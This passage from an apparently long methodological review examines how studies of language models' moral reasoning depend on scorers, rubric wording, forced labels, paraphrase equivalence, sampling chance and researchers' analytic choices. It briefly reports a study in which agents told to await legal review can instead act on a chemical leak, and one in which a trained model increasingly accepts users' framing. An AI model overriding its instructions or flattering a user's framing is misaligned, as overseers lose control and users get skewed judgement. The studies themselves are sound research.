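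Samway and colleagues checked the scorer against two graduate students, one of whom labelled 64 answers and the other eight. About 85 per cent of the scorer's labels matched the first student's, and the scorer found about 85 per cent of the labels that student had chosen. This is good evidence that the scorer could recognise an appeal to equality, but it isn't evidence that such an appeal is deontological. The researchers concede that some of the reasons could belong to either theory, or to another one. The students saw only reasoning written before the choice, so the check doesn't cover the later explanations.

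Another taxonomy divides the same material differently. Hota and Jokinen, in *Conscience conflict?* (2025), collected 300 answers from five models and sorted them under seven headings, including care, justice and pragmatism. Equal treatment, which MoralLens classifies as deontological, would probably go under justice here. Their definition of pragmatism includes minimising harm, which is also a utilitarian aim.

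The boundaries between the categories are uncertain even with seven headings. Hota and Jokinen give two examples in which models object to a biased algorithm because it is unfair, but they label one answer deontological and the other justice-based. A single annotator assigned all the labels, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

### Rubrics and the wording of their criteria

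A rubric can describe a theory in more detail than a heading can, but someone still has to decide which considerations earn credit and how to word them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) examined both decisions using 500 of *MoReBench*'s dilemmas and the rubrics human experts wrote for them. These dilemmas call for a general moral analysis, so the results concern rubrics as a method and don't compare theories.

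They first asked models to write rubrics. Those written by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the human rubrics' content, and those written by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2 per cent. The three leading models' ordinary answers had scored only 68.2 to 71.9 per cent. Part of this difference may come from a more lenient test, since a rubric only had to express the same underlying point as a human criterion.

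Zhu and Lazar then chose 100 dilemmas in which the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content and compared each human rubric with rubrics from 11 models. Across all the comparisons, 5,748 criteria appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in the human one. In one dilemma, a journalist is asked to write about a favourite band whose singer faces misconduct allegations. Only the model's rubric mentioned that being a fan could bias the journalist, and only the human expert's mentioned that another journalist might write the article anyway.

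Longer rubrics explain some of this. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with about 23 for the human experts, and it had the highest ratio, at 4.44. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was still 1.63, even though its rubrics were about as long as the human ones.

Almost half of the criteria found only in model rubrics concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as giving actionable steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar grant that some of these may not be moral considerations. Without that category and the one for admitting uncertainty, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. The human experts did miss relevant considerations, but by a smaller margin than the original ratio suggests.

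Using the models' rubrics instead of the human ones could also favour different theories. Consequences were the subject of 36 per cent of the criteria found only in human rubrics, but 15 per cent of those found only in model rubrics. An answer that traced consequences in detail might therefore score lower under a model's rubric.

The wording of a criterion affected scores even when its content was similar. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria and applied both members of each pair to the same answer. Answers met 81.4 per cent of the human criteria and 89.4 per cent of the model criteria. For the pairs closest in meaning, the difference fell from 8 percentage points to 4. In one pair, both criteria concerned whether a college dormitory would suit a German shepherd. The answer passed the model's version but failed the human version, which required it to assess this "honestly"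 and to consider whether the room was "humane".

Finally, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite any human-written criterion that it judged too specific to one line of argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about as much as the other models, so there is no obvious sign that the changes favoured them.

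Zhu and Lazar conclude, plausibly, that the original scores understated the models' moral reasoning, but more general criteria are also easier to meet. One original criterion gave credit for considering "the bad precedent it could set" if someone habitually ignored a therapist's advice. The new version gives credit for considering how significant the therapist's recommendation is and why the person is hesitating. An answer can now earn the credit without considering what would happen if the choice became a habit, which is the sort of question a rule utilitarian would ask.

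In an application test, a rubric has to be specific to a theory. If "tests whether everyone could act on the same principle" became "considers relevant principles", an answer in Ross's style could score as well as a Kantian one. But specific criteria can also make one theory look harder than another. The rewriting changed the average score by 18.4 points, while *MoReBench* found a difference of only 7.9 points between Kantian and Aristotelian reasoning traces. A modest difference in how strictly the experts worded their criteria for the two theories could account for much of the 7.9-point difference.

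### Letting the model name its theory

Asking the model for the label seems to remove the scorer's judgement. In *Where Paths Split*, the model has to give a one-sentence reason that begins "From a", followed by deontology or utilitarianism and the word "perspective". The researchers count the labels, and they also calculate a utilitarian score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two names at that point:

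U = p_u / (p_u + p_d)

Here p_u is the probability of the first piece of the word "utilitarianism", and p_d the same for "deontology". The score excludes any probability the model assigns to other words. If a model gave utilitarianism 2 per cent, deontology 1 per cent and virtue ethics most of the rest, it would score 67 per cent utilitarian. The instruction to choose between the two names makes such an extreme case unlikely.

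The researchers discarded answers that broke the format, including those that analysed the case under both theories. When they steered models fully towards one theory, they discarded between 1 and 15 per cent of the answers, depending on the model and the theory. An answer that weighed a duty against the outcomes and analysed each separately would therefore not count.

Without steering, three small models labelled 59 to 82 per cent of their reasons utilitarian. Human raters read 100 labelled reasons from each of two models and judged that 81 per cent of Llama's reasons and 85 per cent of Vicuna's fitted their labels. Llama had labelled 61 per cent of its unsteered reasons utilitarian. If 19 per cent of all its labels were wrong and should have named the other theory, the true figure could be anywhere from 42 to 80 per cent, depending on which labels were wrong.

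*Where Paths Split* defends the format by arguing that even people find it hard to say how utilitarian a piece of free text is, while a forced label gives a clean and continuous measure. This is a good reason to use the format for the paper's main purpose, testing whether steering moves a model from one theory towards the other. Forced labels are weaker support for the paper's claim that the unsteered models have a "utilitarian prior", because the models had to choose one of the two theories.

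Open questions about a model's ethics avoid the forced choice but have other problems. Neuman and colleagues asked eight models "What is your ethical logic?" and asked them to place their reasoning within the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The models placed most of their own reasoning in the top two stages, which involve social contracts and universal principles, and placed human reasoning across a wider range of stages. Neuman and colleagues interpret this as idealised self-presentation, since the models may just be fluent in the language of rights and principles.

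The models also ranked five moral concerns. GPT-5, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, Mistral Medium 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 gave identical rankings, with care first and fairness second. In the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, four of these five would pull the lever but not push the man, while Mistral declined to choose in either case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model willing to do both, gave the same ranking except that it put fairness ahead of care.

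## When two wordings mean the same, and what a changed answer then shows

If a model changes its answer when a researcher rewords the prompt, it is tempting to conclude that the model has only a loose hold on the moral theory involved. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model with a stable grasp of a framework answers equivalent prompts alike.
2. These prompts are equivalent.
3. The model's answers to them differ.
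4. So the model's grasp of the framework is not stable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but any of them can be false, and it is especially easy to assume without checking that two wordings are equivalent. Two wordings are equivalent, or paraphrases of each other, if a competent reader would draw the same conclusions from both. A substantive variant changes the theory or the question, so a different verdict may be correct.

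### Opposite questions about one lie

Nokhiz and colleagues base their argument from inconsistency on 36 prompts. They wrote four scenarios and, for each one, three prompts implying deontology, three implying utilitarianism and three implying virtue ethics. Three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters each answered every prompt once. For each model, scenario and framework, the researchers compared the three answers in pairs and counted the pairs in which the answers contradicted each other.

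The highest contradiction rate, 78 per cent, comes from the deontological prompts about the mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. That is seven contradictions in nine pairs, three pairs from each of the three models. The rates over all four scenarios were much lower.

| Framework | Contradictory pairs out of 36 | Rate from these counts (%) | Average printed in the paper (%) |
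|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| Utilitarianism | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| Virtue ethics | 3 | 8 | 13.75 |

The paper's printed average rates for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are higher than those calculated from its results for each model and scenario. Seven of the nine deontological contradictions come from the dementia case, so the wording of its three prompts matters a lot.

Nokhiz and colleagues describe the prompts for each framework as differing only in "surface-level phrasing". In the scenario, a son or daughter lies to their mother by saying that her husband is at the grocery store. In the first deontological prompt, the lie violates a "universal duty" to tell the truth. In the second, telling her the truth would put a rule above "your duty to protect a vulnerable person from unnecessary harm". Both prompts end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying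 in the first and to telling the truth in the second.

A consistent deontologist can therefore answer the two prompts differently.

| Is the lie correct? | Is telling the truth correct? | What the two answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The mother should hear the truth |
| Yes | No | The mother should be spared the truth |
| Yes | Yes | Either choice is permissible |
| No | No | Both choices are wrong |

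Kant would presumably give the first pair of answers, and a follower of Ross who thought the duty to protect her was weightier would give the second. Only the last pair, in which the model gives the same answer twice, is hard to defend, and even that pair makes sense to someone who believes that some dilemmas have no right choice.

The prompts also suggest different versions of deontology. The first describes a duty without exceptions, as in Kant, while the second describes duties that can be weighed against each other, as in Ross. A third describes the child as using honesty as an "absolute law" against the mother's well-being, which is how a utilitarian might object to Kant.

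The prompts for the other frameworks have similar problems. In one scenario, the manager of a public library system has to divide a limited budget. According to one utilitarian prompt, extra money for small rural branches would do more good than added convenience in the city. According to another, dividing the money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A utilitarian would favour the small branches if they believed the first prompt, but would have reason to favour the busy ones if they believed the second. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that such differences in implied utility may explain some of the inconsistency.

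Of the virtue-ethics prompts about an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules, one presents leniency as mercy and another presents dismissal as steadfastness, so the two also concern opposite acts.

Because the prompts are substantive variants, a changed answer doesn't show that a model's grasp of the framework is unstable. The dementia prompts could still support a fairer test, because the facts of the case stay the same. A researcher could work out which act each answer favours and compare the acts. If a model condemned lying in reply to one prompt and telling the truth in reply to the next, its answers would seem inconsistent. The library prompts wouldn't allow this comparison, because they state different facts.

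### How an answer becomes a contradiction

The count of contradictions also depends on how Nokhiz and colleagues detected them. Human annotators and software agents running on Google's Gemini translated each answer into modal logic, a formal language for statements about what must or may be the case. In the branch of modal logic that deals with duties, O(p) means that p is obligatory and P(p) means that p is permissible. O(p) contradicts P(not-p), because nobody may omit an obligatory act. P(p) is compatible with P(not-p), because an act can be optional.

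Translating a permission as an obligation can create a contradiction. Llama's answer to the first library prompt called funding the small branches "morally justifiable" and later "morally correct", which the researchers translated as an obligation. Its answer to the second prompt suggested that a utilitarian could justify funding the busy branches. The researchers count the two answers as inconsistent, since an obligation to fund one group of branches rules out favouring the other. If they had translated "morally justifiable" as "permissible" both times, the answers would have been compatible.

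The worked example for the dementia case is weaker still. Llama didn't answer yes or no to either prompt, and both times it said that lying might be compassionate. It first concluded that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term consequences. The researchers count this as a conflict because the two conclusions don't mean the same thing. But the conclusions don't contradict each other, because both can be true.

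Llama's score in the dementia case confirms that some of the conflicts were not reversals. All three pairs of its answers counted as contradictory. But if each answer calls the lie either right or wrong, at least two must agree, so at most two pairs can be opposed. At least one of the three conflicts must therefore have been about something other than whether the lie was right.

The study suggests that small models emphasise whichever consideration the prompt has just raised, but the 78 per cent figure does not measure how often they reversed their moral judgements.

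### One set of values as rules, outcomes and character

Researchers who try to change only the ethical style of a prompt can also change its content by accident. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a computer program over 15 sessions, with a short statement of values in the model's instructions. One statement favoured openness, defined as preferring bold changes to small adjustments, and another favoured conservation, defined as reusing proven approaches.

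The researchers rewrote each statement as rules to obey, as outcomes to weigh and as traits of character, aiming to keep its commitments the same. They ran each version ten times on a programming-contest problem where higher scores are better. An agent with no stated values averaged 550,220 points.

| Version | Openness: mean score | Openness: words | Conservation: mean score | Conservation: words |
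|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | 133 | 511,544 | 137 |
| Rules | 559,659 | 175 | 478,644 | 174 |
| Outcomes | 561,063 | 173 | 524,396 | 169 |
| Character | 566,676 | 175 | 519,751 | more than 137 |

All three openness rewrites scored below the original, by 5,251 to 12,268 points. The declines for the rules and outcomes versions were statistically significant (p = 0.024 and 0.023), but neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons in the table. The biggest change was a fall of 32,900 points when the conservation statement was rewritten as rules, but it was not significant because scores varied widely between runs. The original openness and conservation statements differed by about 60,000 points, so the values mattered more than the ethical style.

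Liang and colleagues caution that every rewrite was longer than its original, so style alone may not explain the changes. The openness rewrites were 30 to 32 per cent longer. Length may have mattered little on this problem, because a statement of similar length on unrelated matters averaged 549,616 points, almost the same as when no values were given. But in another task, the game 2048, the unrelated text lowered the average score by 18 per cent.

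The rewrites also differ in strength. In the original openness statement, the agent was to "prefer" the bold transformation, while the wording in the rule version was "You MUST take" it. Only the preference allows exceptions when a small adjustment is plainly better. An agent that followed each version perfectly would sometimes write different programs, so the rule version is a substantive variant regardless of its length.

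### Checking equivalence before the test

Researchers can check whether two wordings are equivalent before testing them on a model. Suppose a prompt defines Kant's theory with the sentence "Judge the act by whether you could will everyone to act on its principle." The table gives three invented rewordings.

| Rewording | Relation to the original |
|---|---|
| "Ask whether you could will that everybody acted on the principle behind the act, and judge the act by that." | Paraphrase |
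| "Judge the act by whether things would go better if everyone acted on its principle." | Substantive variant, close to rule utilitarianism |
| "Judge the act by whether it follows the rules that most people accept." | Substantive variant, which replaces Kant's test with social convention |

The second rewording keeps most of Kant's vocabulary, so its difference in meaning is easy to miss. People who know the theories can expose the difference by applying both wordings to cases with clear verdicts. In an ordinary case, such as cheating in an exam, the act is wrong under both wordings. But a reader of the second could approve of lying to the murderer at the door, since fewer people would die if everyone lied to murderers. The test cases should therefore include some that separate a theory from its closest rivals, as the desert-island promise separates act from rule utilitarianism.

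The verdicts have to come from people, not from the model under test. If researchers used the model's verdicts as the standard and the model misread one of two equivalent wordings, they would discard the pair as not equivalent and miss the model's mistake.

Experts can also judge whether two wordings mean the same. They should not know how the model answered or which pairs the researchers consider equivalent. Including some pairs that clearly differ in meaning would show whether the experts were reading carefully. A philosopher who saw the two dementia prompts side by side would probably notice at once that they are about different acts.

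Some studies already check their rewordings. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), models faced choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Each paraphrase had to keep the task's meaning and constraints, read naturally and really change the wording, and each of these points was judged separately. Paraphrases could not add hazards or moral rules. The researchers also read 50 of them and found no changes of meaning. The paraphrases produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices of the four models tested.

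Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of their rewritten Reddit posts. Both reviewers found the core moral conflict intact in every post, and 94 per cent of the posts passed all five checks. But a rewritten post can keep its core conflict and still make the narrator seem more or less to blame, so keeping the conflict is a weaker standard than equivalence.

Finally, researchers should match the wordings in length and strength and make sure they ask about the same act. If one wording has to be longer, also testing the shorter one with neutral padding would help show whether length matters. The openness rewrites would have failed on length, the rule version on strength, and the dementia prompts because they ask about different acts.

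### What people do when the wording changes

A stable grasp of a theory doesn't guarantee identical answers to equivalent prompts. Someone who understands Ross's theory well may find two duties almost equally weighty and decide one way today and the other way tomorrow. A changed verdict in such a close case is little evidence of whether the person understands the theory.

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded the Reddit posts in their study, 54 per cent of the verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 9 per cent of the verdicts that the other party was at fault. Posts that received different verdicts when the same wording was repeated were also more likely to receive a new verdict after rewording. A test of a model's understanding should therefore give most weight to clear cases.

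Consistency can also be a fault, as a comparison with people shows. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of behaviour by altering a few words or even a single letter. In one, a person's reason for cutting off an elder's beard changed from "to shame him" to "to shave him". 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the changed descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

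| Change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. A researcher who mistook the new wordings for paraphrases would have considered GPT-4o-mini stable, even though its ratings mostly failed to reflect the change in meaning.

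Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text more than from similar meaning. That fits the results for the two GPT models better than those for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved about half as far as people's did. All four models were fairly old or small even in 2025. The study didn't include paraphrases, and different people rated the two versions, so it can't show how consistently one person answers equivalent questions. To hold models to a human standard, researchers would need to give people the same paraphrases as the models.

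A better test combines paraphrases with changes of meaning. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, using 50 medical dilemmas in which a model recommends one of two treatments. They reworded the phrases that carried a moral consideration, such as a patient's wishes, replacing between a fifth and all of the words. As a control, they reversed the meaning, so that a patient who preferred one treatment now preferred the other. They also repeated the original prompts unchanged.

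Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual recommendation in about 3 per cent of trials that repeated the same wording. With paraphrases, the rate averaged less than 9 per cent regardless of how many words changed, and the difference from the repeats was not statistically significant. Reversing the meaning raised the rate sharply. The models were therefore responding to the moral content of these phrases, which the low rate under paraphrase could not have shown by itself. The test was fairly undemanding, because Chandak and colleagues reworded one phrase at a time and left the rest of the case unchanged.

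### Rewording or chance

Two answers can also differ only because of random sampling. Suppose a model approves of a lie in 70 per cent of runs, whatever the wording. If a researcher collects one answer to each of two prompts, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, so the model can look inconsistent even though the wording has no effect.

Nokhiz and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt, so their results can't separate contradictions caused by rewording from those that would have arisen without it. They could have run one of the prompts three times and put those answers through the same translation into logic. This would have shown how many contradictions arise without any rewording, including those that the translation creates. Having repeated answers matters more than which statistics are used to compare them.

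Some measures vary more by chance than others. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* gave each of 100 scenarios to five models three times, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict varied between identical runs on 0 to 7 of the scenarios, while the theory the model named as its own varied on 4 to 22. Comparing named theories before and after a rewording would therefore show more chance changes than comparing verdicts.

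The same five models each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of ten paraphrased scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the reversal rate precisely, but the result gives no sign of widespread reversals.

The best evidence that paraphrases can change what models do comes from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak and can stop it at once, but has been instructed to wait for a legal review. Each scenario had five levels of severity and five full paraphrases, and every model faced each combination 100 times.

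At one level of severity, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases. With 100 runs of each paraphrase, chance can't explain a gap that large. It was the largest of 135 gaps, one for each combination of model, scenario and level, so it isn't typical. But all nine models had a gap of at least 46 points in at least one scenario, and eight had one above 50.

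These results show that the answers differ, so the argument now depends on whether the wordings mean the same. Libert and colleagues say the paraphrases keep every number and every morally relevant feature. That is hard to do when rewording a whole scenario, especially when the dilemma depends on an instruction. If one version told the agent slightly more firmly to wait, a different decision might be correct. Blind judgements of how binding the instructions are in each version would help show whether the versions are equivalent.

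Libert and colleagues suggest that a model whose answers change across equivalent paraphrases may have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or may have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings. If the model has an underlying policy, averaging over many paraphrases would bring a researcher closer to it. If it doesn't, the average would describe only its responses to the chosen paraphrases.

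The researchers think their findings suggest that agents based on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scenarios are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the instability depends heavily on the scenario. Llama 3.3's overall score, which combined stability under paraphrase with three other measures, was perfect on the chemical leak but only 0.36 on a scenario about a financial company's data policy.

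### Stable answers that follow the user's framing

*Consistency Is Not Validity* gives a reason to doubt that making a model more consistent would improve its moral judgement. The paper's training rewarded Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, for the quality of its arguments and not for consistency, but the model still became more consistent.

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
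| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whichever party told the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Fables for which it chose the right moral from five | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The trained model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at interpreting fables. It also accepted users' framing more often. The model scored its own replies for this, but a larger model that scored the same replies also found an increase. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may accept the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest one available.

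The researchers trained a single small model and ran each version of the training only once. But the pattern recurred in two variants, one that used invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels and one that also trained the model's private reasoning.

This kind of consistency was also easy to produce without training. With four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict after a swap in only 2.1 per cent of cases. Even arbitrary examples reduced the rate to 4.3 per cent. The chosen examples made the model less likely to side with whoever told the story (26.8 per cent), but it now accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of its replies.

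A model like this could do well on a test that reorders the options but badly on the dementia prompts. It might condemn lying when a prompt describes it as a breach of duty and condemn telling the truth when another prompt describes that as cruelty, yet give the same verdict each time whether "yes" or "no" came first.

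## The choices open to researchers and how they can produce a finding

Researchers who test a model on ethical frameworks must choose a definition, a question, an answer format and a scorer, and more than one option is usually reasonable. Psychologists found in the early 2010s that choices like these can produce a finding even when no real effect exists.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment in which hearing a Beatles song, "When I'm Sixty-Four", apparently made students younger. Adjusted for their fathers' ages, the average age was 20.1 years among students who heard it and 21.5 among those who heard another song (p = 0.040). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

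The data were real and the calculations were correct, but the first version of the report left out most of what the researchers had done. They had tested 34 students, not 20, and dropped a group that heard a children's song. They had also recorded a dozen measures and checked the results after about every ten students. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

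Simmons and colleagues call such decisions researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated experiments with no true effect to see how often at least one analysis would be significant. The rate rose from 5 to 9.5 per cent when researchers could choose between two related outcomes and their average. Allowing three other common choices as well (adding participants, adjusting for gender and dropping a condition) raised it to 60.7 per cent.

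### Selecting a result and choosing in good faith

Some researchers knowingly select results. According to *Big little lies*, a compendium of such practices, more than 60 per cent of the researchers in one survey admitted to reporting only some of their outcome measures. But Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity more than malice. When several analyses are defensible, a researcher who hopes for a result will tend to conclude that the analysis that produces it is right.

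Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises even if a researcher runs only one analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about what to exclude, combine and compare. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value is valid. Someone who fishes for a result computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. But a researcher can also look at the data, make one sensible set of choices and run one test. That test is T(y; φ(y)), because different data would have led to different choices.

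Suppose a researcher expects a new model to be more utilitarian than its predecessor. The new model refuses to answer many of the dilemmas, so the researcher excludes refusals, reasoning that they express no verdict, and finds a significant difference between the models. If the old model had refused more often, the researcher might have counted refusals as failures to give the utilitarian answer, which is also reasonable and would also have favoured the hypothesis. The researcher ran only one test and did nothing dishonest. But a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, and here either way of handling refusals could have produced a significant result.

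### The choices in a framework evaluation

The table lists twelve choices in a study that uses the pharmacist's dilemma, roughly in the order they come up. Each choice has at least two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Theories | Deontology and utilitarianism, whose verdicts are easy to contrast | Virtue ethics as well, because it is a major family |
| Version | Kant's deontology, the best known | Ross's, which allows duties to be weighed |
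| Name or definition | Name, to test what the model knows | Definition, so that model and scorer have the same theory in mind |
| Source of the definition | A philosophy encyclopedia, for accuracy | An earlier benchmark, for comparability |
| Length | One sentence, as a user might write | 200 words, to settle disputed points |
| Position | System prompt, where developers put standing instructions | User's message, beside the dilemma |
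| Question | "Should she steal it?", which asks for a decision | "May she steal it?", which leaves room for optional acts |
| Answer format | Yes or no, which is easy to count | Free text, which allows "it depends" |
| Refusals | Leave out, because they contain no verdict | Count, because they are part of the model's behaviour |
| Scorer | A language model, which is cheap and can be rerun | Philosophers, who know the theories |
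| Model version | The newest, which people are using | An older one, which earlier studies used |
| Date | One day, so that the software stays the same | Several weeks, so that no single day decides the result |

If each choice has two options, there are 2,560 possible designs, given that a prompt that only names a framework involves no choice of source or length. Some of these choices change what is being studied. Kant's theory and Ross's are different, so a difference between their results is itself a finding. The problem arises when a researcher tries both and reports the more striking result as a finding about "deontology".

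### Twelve analyses of one question

Three of these choices are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the researcher who compares the old and new models has three definitions of utilitarianism, two forms of the question and two ways to treat refusals. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. Suppose also that the models don't differ, so each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a significant result. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

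1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The researcher would then have a 46 per cent chance of something to report.

Real analyses of this kind are not independent, because all twelve use the same models and probably the same dilemmas. If the new model happens to do well on those dilemmas, most of the twelve results will move together. The two treatments of refusals also share every answer that isn't a refusal, so if neither model ever refuses, both treatments give identical results and only six different analyses remain. Even if those six were independent, the chance would be 26 per cent.

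*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models the same problem for several correlated outcomes in one study. The table below applies that approach to the twelve analyses, assuming that the test statistics are normally distributed and that every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between any two analyses | Chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 (%) |
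|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 19 |
| 1 | 5 |

Under these assumptions, the chance is at most 46 per cent. But when the correlation is 0.8, it is still almost four times the nominal 5 per cent.

This calculation covers only findings that arise by chance, which larger samples make easier to tell from true differences between the models. A wording can also have a real effect. If one of the three definitions suits the new model, the difference under that definition will become more significant as the researcher collects more answers. The result will be reproducible, but the researcher may present it as a finding about utilitarian reasoning in general when it applies only to one definition.

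### Cheap reruns and missing prompts

A psychologist who wants to try another version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more people. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that running another version on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and that researchers have at least as many defensible versions to choose from. Standard AI benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave researchers fewer choices. Moral evaluations leave more choices open because researchers often write the prompts themselves.

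Researchers also usually revise a prompt several times before the run that they report. This is often necessary, because a first draft may be unclear or produce answers that a program can't parse. But researchers see the answers before each revision, and one who stops revising when the answers "make sense" may be stopping when they fit the hypothesis. The paper then doesn't mention the discarded prompts or any models that the researcher tried and left out.

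Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because rerunning the reported prompt can show only that this version produces the reported result. Himmelreich, for example, reran the original trolley prompt and got largely the same result.

Vaccaro illustrated the range of possible findings by testing whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways to present the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The anchoring index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people, but it ranged from below zero to above 1 in the models. A negative index means that estimates moved away from the anchor.

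A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring "across three models from different families" or no anchoring at all. The full range of results probably exaggerates this danger, because each version used only one estimation question and a careful researcher would average over several. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration, not as a study of anchoring.

### How often the choices change a conclusion

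The largest count comes from text annotation, in which a model labels texts and a researcher analyses the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 annotation tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

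Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in 50 per cent. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect. When the human labels showed no effect, labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models, showed an effect 26 per cent of the time. When the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time.

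Some of these disagreements are slight. If human labels give p = 0.04 and a model's labels give p = 0.06, the model's conclusion counts as wrong although the results barely differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the risk of error approached 70 per cent, but they were also frequent far from it.

Baumann and colleagues also examined what a researcher could achieve by deliberately choosing a model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant result for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3 per cent of the true effects. The first figure is less surprising than it sounds, because each task had at least 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests would produce at least one false positive by chance 99 per cent of the time. The reversals are more worrying, because chance rarely turns a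 true effect into a significant opposite one.

Prompt design seemed to matter little in their analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was together accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the explained variance, which was itself only 15 per cent of the total. This doesn't show that the choice of words is harmless, because these are two broad features of a prompt, and the analysis accounted separately for how accurate the labels were, which wording also affects.

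These numbers don't transfer directly to moral evaluation. Human labels provide a standard for annotation, but a leaning test has no correct answer, so nobody can count its wrong conclusions in the same way. A moral evaluation also studies the model itself, so replacing the model changes the question, whereas annotation uses the model only as an instrument. The models behind these numbers also date from 2025 or earlier.

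The results apply most directly to the scorer, because a model that sorts answers into deontological and consequentialist ones is annotating them. The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent, with some models, for classifying ideology or the way a text frames an issue. Sorting moral reasons by theory looks more like classifying ideology or framing than detecting humour.

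Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, studied models that answer questionnaires in place of people, a use closer to a leaning test. In a sample of 85 people, belief in a just world correlated at 0.26 with a preference for white over black Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its sampling settings, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of the questions. The simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. In one case, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

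A sample of 85 people is small, and when Cummins split it in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations were about as far from the human figure as the halves were from each other, which weakens the case that the simulations were unusually inaccurate. It doesn't weaken the evidence that the choices mattered, because all 252 versions simulated the same 85 people. The range of results was just as wide among the versions with a temperature of zero, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain the variation.

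Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for ethical frameworks. Himmelreich's replication shows that such choices can overturn a published conclusion in this field, but one case can't show how often that happens.

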